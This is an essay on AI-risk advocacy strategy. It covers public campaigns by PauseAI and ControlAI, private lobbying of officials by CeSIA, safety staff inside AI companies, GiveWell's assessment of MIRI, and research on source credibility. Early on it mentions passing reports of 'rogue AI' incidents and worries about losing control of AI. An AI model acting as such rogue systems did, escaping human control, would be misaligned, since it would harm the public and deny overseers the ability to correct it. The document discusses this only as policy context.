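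By autumn 2026 MIRI was announcing that "the global conversation on AI has begun", citing three developments: a resignation from Anthropic, calls for a possible slowdown by chief executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies, and a series of incidents involving rogue AI. The resignation was Jacob Coxon's, reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). The book may have influenced some of these people or made the public readier to listen to them. But insiders were behind two of the three developments, so MIRI's list is at least as encouraging for those who favor approaching company staff as for those who favor going to the public.

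### Whether the earlier audiences are used up

Ruthenis makes a stronger claim, that further attempts to persuade researchers, American officials and online enthusiasts have almost no value. Ruthenis bases this on a distinction between persuasion, which changes what people believe, and framing, which changes how much weight they give to beliefs they already have. Persuasion works poorly on people who know a subject well, and it works best the first time anyone tries it. Ruthenis thought that by early 2025 everyone in the three groups who could be convinced already had been. The general public, by contrast, had barely heard the argument.

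Ruthenis would reach the public through newspapers, comedians and podcasts with a broad audience, without jargon. One suggestion was to ask who would control a superintelligence if anybody could, since few people want governments, corporations or billionaires to have that much power. For specialists, Ruthenis somewhat reluctantly suggested that campaigners instead present today's AI as a poor route to an ambitious future, so that they no longer sound like enemies of technology.

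If first impressions matter so much, a bad one is damaging. Ruthenis therefore criticised PauseAI for protesting before most people knew about the issue, because many would first encounter it as the obsession of "crazy fringe protestors". An organiser replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones, but attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40. Another user remembered joining large protests in Germany that had grown without months of small ones. A third answered that those had drawn on a long local tradition of protest, but nobody offered systematic evidence.

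The case for informing the public does not depend on Ruthenis's claim that little more could be gained by trying to persuade the earlier audiences. That claim now looks doubtful. One commenter objected at the time that machine learning researchers were constantly revising their views, and the company employees who called for a possible slowdown in 2026 came from much the same community. Some members of Congress, who belonged to another group Ruthenis had given up on, told MIRI that its book had influenced them.

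### What the groups ask people to do

PauseAI holds public protests to demand a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. Its American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they support the group's proposed solutions. It does not allow members to break the law.

ControlAI, which began its campaign in Britain in December 2024, mostly asks people to contact those in power. ControlAI's *Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence, such as a ban on deliberately developing it and a licensing system for advanced AI. The second is to inform lawmakers, civil servants, journalists and others, and ask each to take a position. Anyone can do this without joining the organisation.

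Other campaigners put pressure on the companies directly. Michaël Trazzi had found a brief PauseAI protest too easy to ignore, so in 2025 he spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He later organised Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 where protesters demanded that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. Soares spoke at the protest, although MIRI does not organise protests itself, which it considers outside its strengths. In 2024 MIRI asked supporters to talk to friends and family about the danger and vote with it in mind, and by 2026 it was also asking them to contact their representatives.

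### From concern to a legislator

In 2009 mattnewport could not see what an average person was supposed to do about AI, apart from giving money. ControlAI's British campaign offers one answer. A worried person joins the mailing list and uses an online tool to write to a politician. The politician may then sign a statement that recognises the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Signatories can then raise the matter in debates or propose changes to the law.

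lgonza and the co-author give figures for each step. ControlAI's list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which by themselves brought in an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By May 2026, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed. The House of Lords had already debated the risk twice that January. In March a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, though the House of Commons had not considered it by the time the two authors wrote. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose, and the estimate for the emails is rough.

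An email takes a few minutes, so even at these odds an ordinary person can do something useful. But mass letter-writing may not be the best method. Most of the signatures came from briefings by about three full-time staff, and nearly half of the politicians who had not already given their support signed after a meeting.

Older campaigns suggest that large numbers matter more when a law is being passed. In 2005 Friends of the Earth started the Big Ask, in which around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs to demand binding climate legislation. The government included a bill in its programme 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. A coalition of more than 100 organisations backed that campaign, and most people already accepted that climate change was a problem. Fewer people also act than express concern. Before the 2024 election, Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters but generated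 only 10,315 emails to candidates, about one for every 22 pledges.

In the United States, ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. Since September 2026, those people have also been able to cite a specific bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set clear rules. The bill has not become law. Legislators can safely ignore such messages unless the issue also affects how people vote, and a 2025 Seismic poll found that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Ruthenis relayed another user's idea for making voters care more, which was to run a candidate in the 2028 election who would expect to lose but would force the others to discuss the issue.

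### Whether to lead with extinction

Some campaigners would rather begin with what people already worry about. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to a general audience, told Transformer that extinction was his primary concern but that the movement had to take "side roads", such as children's safety and data centres. McCoy said that the problems with jobs, surveillance and the rest all came from a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, doubted that the movement would find solutions that benefited people from places like India if they had no voice in it.

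Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that hiding one's real fear behind a lesser one is dishonest, and that listeners tend to notice because arguments about a danger the speaker considers secondary never quite make sense. The remedies also differ, since a law against deepfakes would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. There may also be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. Soares adds that frankness is better received. At one dinner, guests who were worried about AI mentioned only terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was much more afraid of a superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years. Soares did not name the official, so nobody else can check the story.

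ControlAI refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because they do not address the risk of extinction. Anton Leicht, a commentator who opposes any mass movement, fears that a coalition built around everybody's concerns would drop extinction when it came to writing laws. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever is organised will shape the result.

The charge of dishonesty applies only to people who conceal something. Sherman says openly what he fears most, and someone who sincerely cares about jobs deceives nobody by talking about them. The charge is fair against a campaigner who thinks that only extinction matters but recruits people by talking about deepfakes, because that campaigner is hiding the danger the public is supposed to have a right to know about.

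Someone can take a position between these by talking about several dangers and being candid about all of them. In June 2026 MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. Its writers give their honest opinions on each topic, hoping that readers who have never thought about extinction will become more willing to hear MIRI's views on it.

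## The case for persuading officials and company insiders directly

Experts and voters both need someone with the authority to act on a warning. Some campaigners therefore approach officials and company staff directly and in private, which people in politics call the inside game. The outside game is public pressure on the same decision-makers through the press, petitions and protests.

In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) argued that public writing about AI strategy leaves out most of the work that matters. Segerie co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and has tried to persuade both the public and officials. About 70 per cent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. He asks who persuaded the British prime minister Rishi Sunak to worry about AI, and who negotiated the Seoul commitments that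 prompted most leading companies to publish safety frameworks. He does not know many of the answers, and CeSIA had no part in most of the events he lists.

Whom to approach depends on the country's constitution. In France, Segerie would rather brief the two or three people who matter in the executive than try to persuade a parliament with little say over AI. British prime ministers come from Parliament, and backbenchers can force a government to act, so ControlAI's campaign among MPs makes more sense there. International forums such as the G7 have no parliament to lobby.

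### How the inside game works

A campaigner first has to decide who should do what. Tom Kalil, a former deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggests imagining a laptop that makes any press release written on it come true. The release has to name each organisation and the action it takes.

The next step is to find the document that would bring this about and the person writing it. In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, Kalil explained that governments act through documents, such as executive orders, bills and calls for research proposals. When people asked how he got a line into the State of the Union address, he said he had talked to the speechwriter. He also warned that a report on research gaps does not by itself close them.

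Segerie describes three ways to handle a meeting with a minister's adviser. Newcomers tend to use what he calls the bazooka, an urgent prepared message that ignores whatever the adviser is working on. This can work in a parliament, where a campaigner who puts off one member has hundreds left. In the executive branch, perhaps three or four people matter, and they all know each other. Segerie has done better as a "useful assistant", sending short notes on the adviser's current problem even when it has little to do with extinction. Weeks or months later, the adviser may call with a question closer to the campaigner's concern. By then the adviser trusts the campaigner, who can explain the real danger. Segerie adds that a campaigner who never explains it risks becoming a sycophant.

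Campaigners can sometimes write part of an official document themselves. A UNESCO working group was drafting a report on red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. The draft covered human misuse but not the behaviour of AI systems, and it barely mentioned loss of control. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, which the group added to the draft. CeSIA also helped add questions on whistleblower protection and risk thresholds to the Hiroshima AI Process questionnaire, which AI companies use to report publicly on their practices.

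The official who collects everyone's comments has even more influence. Dean Ball was the main author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that agencies often asked for conflicting changes, and that whoever was drafting the document decided between them.

A specialist can also join an official's staff. If an agency had no expert and no money to hire one, Kalil would ask whether it could find a desk and a phone for someone it would not have to pay. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, makes similar placements. It trains people with technical expertise and helps them into one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* explains that sponsoring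 organisations pay the congressional fellows, whom the law treats as temporary employees of Congress. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, and Kalil's former deputy, Kumar Garg, argue in ChinaTalk's *Doing Big Things in Policy* that such work rewards immersion and coalition-building more than technical brilliance.

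Worried staff at an AI company have to make safety measures easy to accept. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research imagined ten employees who fear losing control of AI, at a company that does not take the danger seriously. They have so little political capital that they must be easier to put up with than to fire. Their measures must use few resources, and management will drop any that make other people's work harder. Shlegeris imagined them having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. A commenter with experience at Google guessed 0.3 per cent, and thought that almost any useful measure would affect other people's work, with the possible exception of checking the company's own use of its models after the fact.

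### What officials need from experts and from the public

Officials need detail from experts, usually at short notice, so an expert who can answer the same day is more useful to them than one who will publish a thorough study next year. According to Ball, the White House chief of staff can look only about ten days ahead, and people there who want advice want it immediately. Ball received policy memos with no background and had two hours to comment on them.

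Officials also want something to point to if anyone attacks their decision. In memos, Segerie often tells an adviser that a proposal carries no political risk because another official document already uses the same framing.

Public support can make it politically safer for officials to back a policy. In a poll for CeSIA, French people of all parties supported red lines for AI by nine to one, and Segerie uses the result to reassure advisers that they can safely back the idea. An earlier draft of his essay said that the general public had no power. He withdrew the remark because public concern is the main reason child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries, regardless of which risks experts rank first. Public concern therefore also limits which dangers advisers have time for.

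### Political will as the bottleneck

Segerie's second essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), argues that governments and companies are failing to use good ideas they already have. For example, sellers of synthetic DNA could screen orders so that nobody can buy the material to make a dangerous virus. The US AI Action Plan mentioned such screening, but the law still did not require it. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic its highest score, 35 per cent. A company that adopted every best practice found in the industry would have scored 59 per cent.

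Segerie blames a lack of belief among the 100 to 1,000 people worldwide who have the most influence on AI policy. He estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. On his scale of belief and action, officials at level 0 know that serious people see a big problem, those at level 1 are convinced, those at level 2 push for action, and those at level 3 do so even alone or at some sacrifice. He thinks at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached level 0. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, or 7 per cent, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and he put about three at level 3. Apart from the count of 40, these claims are one campaigner's impressions, and Segerie acknowledges that he runs a think tank that does the kind of work he wants more of.

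Industry meets officials far more often than civil society or academics do. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and Segerie wants at least as many advocates as researchers. He also asks donors to fund several organisations with the same message, because one half-hour meeting changes almost nothing and people take a warning more seriously when they hear it from independent sources.

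Some readers doubted that today's safety measures would work on more capable systems. Segerie replied that he did not expect them to control a superintelligence, but that incident reports and outside testing would at least show when current methods had begun to fail.

### The document that named no risk

Segerie found that almost all the think tanks whose members discussed extinction freely with him obscured the subject in public. In one case, around ten civil society organisations prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had signed a public call for red lines on AI, and Segerie says that they privately take catastrophic risk seriously. Their text referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. They wanted the submission to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials would dismiss all of it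 if it named a danger those officials did not believe in. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, pressed the others to name the risks, and eventually sent its own submission that named them.

Leaving extinction out of the letter could work if the letter led to meetings where the organisations explained what they feared. Until then, an official who reads it may conclude that even the specialists are not worried. A commenter raised the same problem with CeSIA's website, from which CeSIA had removed its page on risks. Segerie called the removal an error but said restoring the material was not a priority, since the website accounted for almost none of CeSIA's influence.

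Segerie saw the same silence in 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, only one of which contained the word "takeover". A reader who searched for the idea instead of the word found concerns about loss of control in 108. Segerie checked again and counted about ten that described a threat to humanity's existence. This is weaker evidence of self-censorship than the joint letter, because many of these organisations may not share the worry.

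People who work with officials have reasons to be careful about mentioning extinction. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023) is a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Olivia Jimenez, who had moved to Washington. Jimenez had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction. She was often tempted to mention it briefly and move on to terrorists and cyberattacks, which take less explaining. But she suspected, as Duleba later did at MIRI, that calm talk about balancing innovation and safety would not prepare officials for drastic measures.

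### Capture, reversal and secrecy

Insiders may come to serve the institution they meant to influence. Advisers have a reason to leave out unwelcome news, because those who keep bringing it may not be invited back. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI criticised Segerie for measuring success by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Officials tend to cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show only that CeSIA has adapted to them. Segerie takes this criticism seriously, but thinks that outsiders who demand a moratorium neglect modest measures that could pass, such as mandatory incident reporting.

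Company managers may present their safety staff as proof of caution while ignoring their advice. Shlegeris argues that ten such people are much better than none, and usually advises them to stay if the company has few others. Staying is worthwhile only if they can still change something, and a good test is whether the company has ever accepted a measure that slowed it down or cost it money. Employees can also exert influence by criticising the company when they leave. One commenter counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, though others disputed some of the cases. Segerie wants campaigners to approach company staff because staff can press chief executives to speak more candidly, and chief executives have easy access to heads of state.

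Secondments make critics suspect that donors are capturing the government. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) reported critics' fear that focusing on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict the companies sooner. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon, which ran the fellowships, replied that they did not serve particular policy goals and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. AI companies pay for placements too. In *Top British AI expertise to help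 spark renewal of public services*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced a year-long scheme for AI specialists with $1 million from Meta.

The next government can undo what insiders achieve, as when Ball's Action Plan replaced President Biden's order on AI. Segerie concedes that access to an executive can vanish on election day, and that legislatures and public pressure are slower but more durable. But institutions can outlast the people in them. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed some Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists who spend a year in federal agencies, but FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* reported 17 new ones in 2026. Segerie also advises campaigners to explain the reasons for a measure, because officials who do not understand it cannot defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

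Outsiders cannot check most of what insiders say they have done. Segerie believes that CeSIA was the first organisation to present on loss of control at three major international institutions, but he will not name the institutions publicly. A colleague suggested that outside pressure had made possible the successes he credited to insiders. Segerie partly agreed, but answered that someone still had to use the opportunities this pressure created. A reader who works in French AI policy warned that nobody outside sees a bad briefing, so nobody corrects it. The reader added that one clumsy organisation could ruin relations with the few officials who matter without anyone finding out why.

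Hidden relationships are more dangerous than private memos. Habryka had often heard of people in Washington who recruited others worried about extinction into important policy jobs and asked them to play down their connections. He feared a fierce backlash if the public found out, and thought trust would be very hard to rebuild. Jimenez thought people could keep their affiliations private as long as they answered direct questions honestly.

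### Combining the audiences

Going to officials first makes sense when time is short and a few people have the authority to make the decision. Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs is a famous precedent. A lasting halt to AI development, however, would need much wider support than anyone can build through private meetings.

Convincing experts before the public makes sense when the danger is distant and parts of the argument are still untested. Habryka and Jimenez disagreed about when this stopped being true of AI. Habryka said that people in AI governance had spent about five years urging others to stay out of the media, and that policy changed only after some ignored them in 2023. He thought campaigners could have spoken out at least a year earlier, and perhaps made progress as early as 2015. Jimenez doubted that they could have spoken out before ChatGPT without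 facing the ridicule they feared. Anyone who starts with experts should decide in advance what event will start the public phase, because they can always find a reason to wait.

Public pressure helps insiders most when a sympathetic official has a specific measure ready but fears the political consequences. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has warned that awareness without concrete proposals can lead to harmful reactions, including new companies joining the race. Segerie replies that campaigners now have clear requests. After a violent attack by someone influenced by warnings about AI, Transformer suggested that such violence was foreseeable when people issued warnings before building a coalition to turn anger into political action. Ngo's and Transformer's arguments both favour preparing the measure and the coalition before starting the campaign.

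People disagree about how much public pressure reaches officials. CeSIA helped bring about a French video on superintelligence that drew five million views, but Segerie says CeSIA's policy successes came from face-to-face conversations. A reader objected that politicians need votes and so must respond to a public that cares. This objection applies more to a legislator than to a French minister's adviser, who is not elected.

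Different organisations can also address different audiences. Segerie says that mature policy fields work this way, because a group known for campaigning has trouble getting into diplomatic meetings. A quiet organisation can still invite outspoken speakers. AI Safety Connect, which holds events alongside international AI summits, had Yampolskiy present his case for near-certain doom to policymakers, and some left shaken. Dividing audiences between organisations requires enough people, and Segerie thinks that perhaps five in all of France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. The organisations also need to be open about who works with whom, because a journalist who uncovered hidden ties between quiet and outspoken groups could discredit both.

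## How endorsers and institutional features affect a risk organisation's credibility

Officials and donors who cannot check a warning about AI have to judge the people who bring it. The charity evaluator GiveWell faced this problem with MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and published most of its reasoning. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wanted to know which outward signs should lead an outsider to trust an organisation whose main claim nobody could yet test, and he later decided that he had misread the most important one.

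### What Karnofsky asked for

Karnofsky judged the claim separately from the organisation from the start. His view, published in a June 2010 post (GiveWell, 2010), was that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a good use of a donor's money.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and other institute staff. He told them he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But he knew little about AI research, so he looked at what better-informed people did. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute, and those he knew personally disagreed with it for much the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had spoken at the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, but few had explicitly endorsed the institute's mission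 and its ability to carry it out.

The staff named two supporters. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the institute had raised in the past year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. According to the staff, he found nobody and became a donor. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn, and said talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

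Karnofsky also asked for achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications or products that sell. The institute had published in philosophy, but he doubted that this work was relevant. Though he did not believe that its mission strictly required such achievements, he thought that people with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into work that outsiders recognise, and that trying would test them against something other than their own intuitions.

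The staff agreed about publications and were already trying to publish in academic journals. One plan was to have a panel of recognised experts interpret the research on subjects such as diet, partly to demonstrate the institute's competence. They were less sure about patents and products, because knowledge that helped other people build AI could bring on the disaster they wanted to prevent. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as translation software, but they did not agree. Anyone who warns about a technology has this difficulty, because building it is the most convincing proof of competence but also gives the builder a stake in its success.

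### The 2012 critique and the reply

By May 2012 Karnofsky had read most of what the Singularity Institute had published, and he no longer thought his doubts were a layman's misunderstandings. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he made three objections to the institute's argument. An AI designed to have good goals would probably still go wrong, because nobody could test the design first. The institute had ignored the difference between an agent, which acts by itself, and a tool like Google Maps, which only suggests a route. Its scenario also depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence, which he considered unlikely. He expected the institute's work to have no effect on the risk of extinction, but thought that any effect it did have would be to increase the risk.

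Karnofsky's doubts about endorsers had grown more specific. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement in which either endorsed the institute's particular views, and their talks suggested that they disagreed. Thiel wanted faster innovation, which would be odd if he expected AI to be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that transparency and strong institutions would provide safety. Karnofsky thought they might be supporting the conference, or ambitious technology in general. A clear statement from them would have shifted his view "somewhat".

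He also complained that the institute avoided tests of its ability, and that its staff claimed unusual rationality without the achievements to support it. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, or 22 per cent of that year's $541,080 budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become executive director, read a draft and conceded that many of the complaints were correct, which Karnofsky counted as a significant point in the institute's favour. In his full response, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser agreed that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and explained that it "hasn't tried very hard to get them". He was prouder that the leading AI textbook discussed researchers associated with the institute and left out the much larger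 academic field of machine ethics.

Muehlhauser also proposed a division of labour with the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. The Oxford group could bring credibility to the subject through peer-reviewed papers, university press books and media appearances. The Singularity Institute could do things too strange for a university, such as publishing a Harry Potter story that attracted young mathematicians. Bostrom independently made much the same point and added that an academic base made it easier to reach postdoctoral researchers, policymakers and journalists, while an outside group could hire people with unusual backgrounds.

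This was a good answer to the question of how to make the subject respectable, but it did less to help a donor judge whether the Singularity Institute itself was competent, because Oxford's reputation applied only to the people who worked there. On competence, Muehlhauser offered reforms. The institute had won judgments against the two former employees who took the money, though it had recovered only a few thousand dollars, and at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly. He rejected commercial products as a distraction and pointed out that a forecast about the next 30 years cannot provide quick feedback.

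### What an endorsement is worth

Karnofsky was treating endorsements as evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows how strong such evidence can be. To take invented figures, suppose an outsider gives an unusual claim a 5 per cent chance of being sound, and experts who examine such claims publicly endorse 30 per cent of the sound ones and 3 per cent of the unsound ones.

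The starting odds are 5 to 95. An endorsement is ten times as likely for a sound claim as for an unsound one (30 per cent against 3 per cent), so it multiplies the odds by ten, to 50 to 95. That is a probability of about 34 per cent.

Suppose the organisation had also asked ten other experts and all of them declined. An expert declines 70 per cent of the time when the claim is sound and 97 per cent of the time when it is not, so each refusal multiplies the odds that the claim is sound by 70/97, or about 0.72. Ten refusals multiply the odds by about 0.04. The outsider's probability should then fall to 2 per cent, which is lower than it was before anyone endorsed the claim.

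| Experts who endorse | Experts who decline | Probability that the claim is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 34% |
| 1 | 10 | 2% |
| 2 | 9 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 79% |

A list of endorsers therefore means little unless the reader knows how many people the organisation asked. If it quietly approached 33 experts about an unsound claim, it would still have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one endorsement. Soares's account of seeking praise for his book is unusually helpful because it also covers the people who declined or never answered.

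The multiplication also assumes that the experts judge independently. If all ten declined for one shared reason, such as a fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues, their refusals are about as much evidence as one refusal, and the probability is 28 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The same applies to endorsers who persuaded one another or relied on the same friend's opinion.

An expert who has never heard of a claim will say nothing about it whether or not it is sound, so their silence, unlike a refusal to endorse the claim, should not change the odds that it is sound. If Muehlhauser was right that the institute had hardly asked anyone, most of the endorsements were missing because the experts had not considered the claim. The exceptions were the people Karnofsky had talked to himself, who had considered the argument and disagreed.

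### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky eventually reached a similar conclusion. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that in 2012 he had expected every important subject to have a community of experts. Since the experts on advanced AI did not endorse MIRI's arguments, he had inferred that they knew of strong objections and were not bothering to state them. His best guess at the objection was the distinction between tools and agents.

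Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing the risk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and got a great deal of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky had skimmed the book beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message was so close to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success. He heard that many of its points were new to people in the field, and he did not see any of them use his argument about tools.

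By early 2015, Holden Karnofsky had concluded that no academic discipline was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the dangers of advanced AI, a phrase he repeated in Open Philanthropy's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He became less inclined to treat missing endorsements as a sign that an argument is wrong, but he still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw.

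The reception of *Superintelligence* is also the closest this history comes to a test of what a credible source adds. Bostrom, an Oxford professor, made much the same case as MIRI, and it was much better received. His position may not fully explain the difference, because Karnofsky thought Bostrom had stated the argument more clearly and carefully, and excitement about machine learning was growing at the same time.

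### What MIRI received

Accepting the claim did not settle whether MIRI was any good. By then Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell, and its staff spent much of 2016 trying to find out. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results. Four technical advisers, including Steinhardt and Amodei, took part in the review, and Open Philanthropy also paid seven computer science professors and a graduate student for outside opinions. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme.

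Most reviewers found the work technically demanding but unimpressive. The advisers compared all of it to what a clever, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 "despite our strong reservations". It did so partly because it thought its own assessment might be wrong, since so few people were qualified to make one, and partly because MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values in detail as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested. It chose the amount partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had ever received.

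A year later, a single review strongly influenced Open Philanthropy's decision to fund MIRI. A machine learning researcher who was interested in safety and regarded in the field as outstanding wrote very positively about MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy's account of the 2017 grant, gave the review as one of two main reasons for awarding $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research after weighing its advisers' views, and the review persuaded it only that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

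Further grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020 brought its general support for MIRI to roughly $14.6 million. This support shows that one endorsement from the right person can help an organisation more than many celebrity endorsements, if the audience knows whose endorsement matters. It does not show that MIRI's research was right, and MIRI itself later judged that much of its research programme had failed.

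### Experiments on source credibility

Most audiences judge a source without commissioning academic reviews. Psychologists who study how ordinary readers do this define source credibility by how a source appears to them. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes it as a source's perceived willingness and capability to provide reliable information, so a source can be credible in this sense and still be wrong.

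In the classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article carried the name of either a source that most students trusted or one that most did not. The submarine article named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 per cent did. The students had given their opinions on the same questions five days earlier, in what they thought was an unrelated survey.

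Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which students moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted those in which they moved away. The net shift was 23.0 per cent for trusted sources and 6.6 per cent for distrusted ones. On submarines it was 36 per cent for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The students learned the same number of facts from both kinds of source, so they had evidently read the distrusted articles but not believed them. The future of cinemas was an exception, as a movie gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

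Every article had two versions, which drew opposite conclusions from essentially the same facts, and either version could carry either name. Oppenheimer's name therefore made students more likely to believe whichever conclusion they read, that the submarine was practical or that it was not. One of those conclusions had to be wrong, and his reputation increased belief in it just as much.

Four weeks later the advantage had disappeared. Agreement with trusted sources had fallen and agreement with distrusted ones had risen, leaving net shifts of about 12 and 14 per cent respectively. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with the source they had distrusted. This "sleeper effect" might help an organisation with a poor reputation, but they did not expect it where people automatically associate a speaker with a position, as many people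 associate Yudkowsky with the end of the world. Their main results came from only 61 students, who had to read what they were given. The experiment had no neutral source for comparison, so it could not show whether a good reputation helps or a bad one hurts.

Later research has found smaller effects of credibility than the contrast between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* suggests. Researchers usually express these effects as d or g, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, which combined many studies and put the immediate effect of credibility on attitudes at d = 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical method. At 0.35, the average person who heard from the credible source is more persuaded than about 64 per cent of those who heard from the less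 credible one. The effect varied with people's prior knowledge, the strength of their existing attitudes and the delay before researchers asked them.

For health claims on social media, the effect is smaller still. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and estimated that experts were only slightly more persuasive than non-experts (g = 0.20, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), so the true effect could be close to zero. Expert organisations were no more persuasive than individual experts. One reason for the small effect may be that patients know things about living with an illness that doctors don't. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so the result may not apply directly to AI risk.

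Sometimes the source of a message makes no difference. In a field study of notices urging residents of a university hall to take the stairs, attributing the message to a doctor and a leading medical journal worked no better than attributing it to a student and Facebook. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?* suggests that residents may not have noticed the source, or may have trusted any notice the university allowed on its walls. If the second explanation is right, where a warning appears can matter more than the source it cites. That would favour people like Segerie, who try to get a paragraph into an official document.

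### Which features are evidence of being right

No experiment has varied the features of an AI risk organisation one at a time, but the GiveWell case and the research on health messages allow a rough judgment about each feature. The features that impress an audience are often weak evidence that the organisation is correct.

A university affiliation mainly helps an organisation get people to listen. It is also some evidence of the staff's ability, since it indicates that they were selected by recognised standards. It is much weaker evidence that a particular forecast is right, because universities employ people on both sides of most disputes, including the one over AI.

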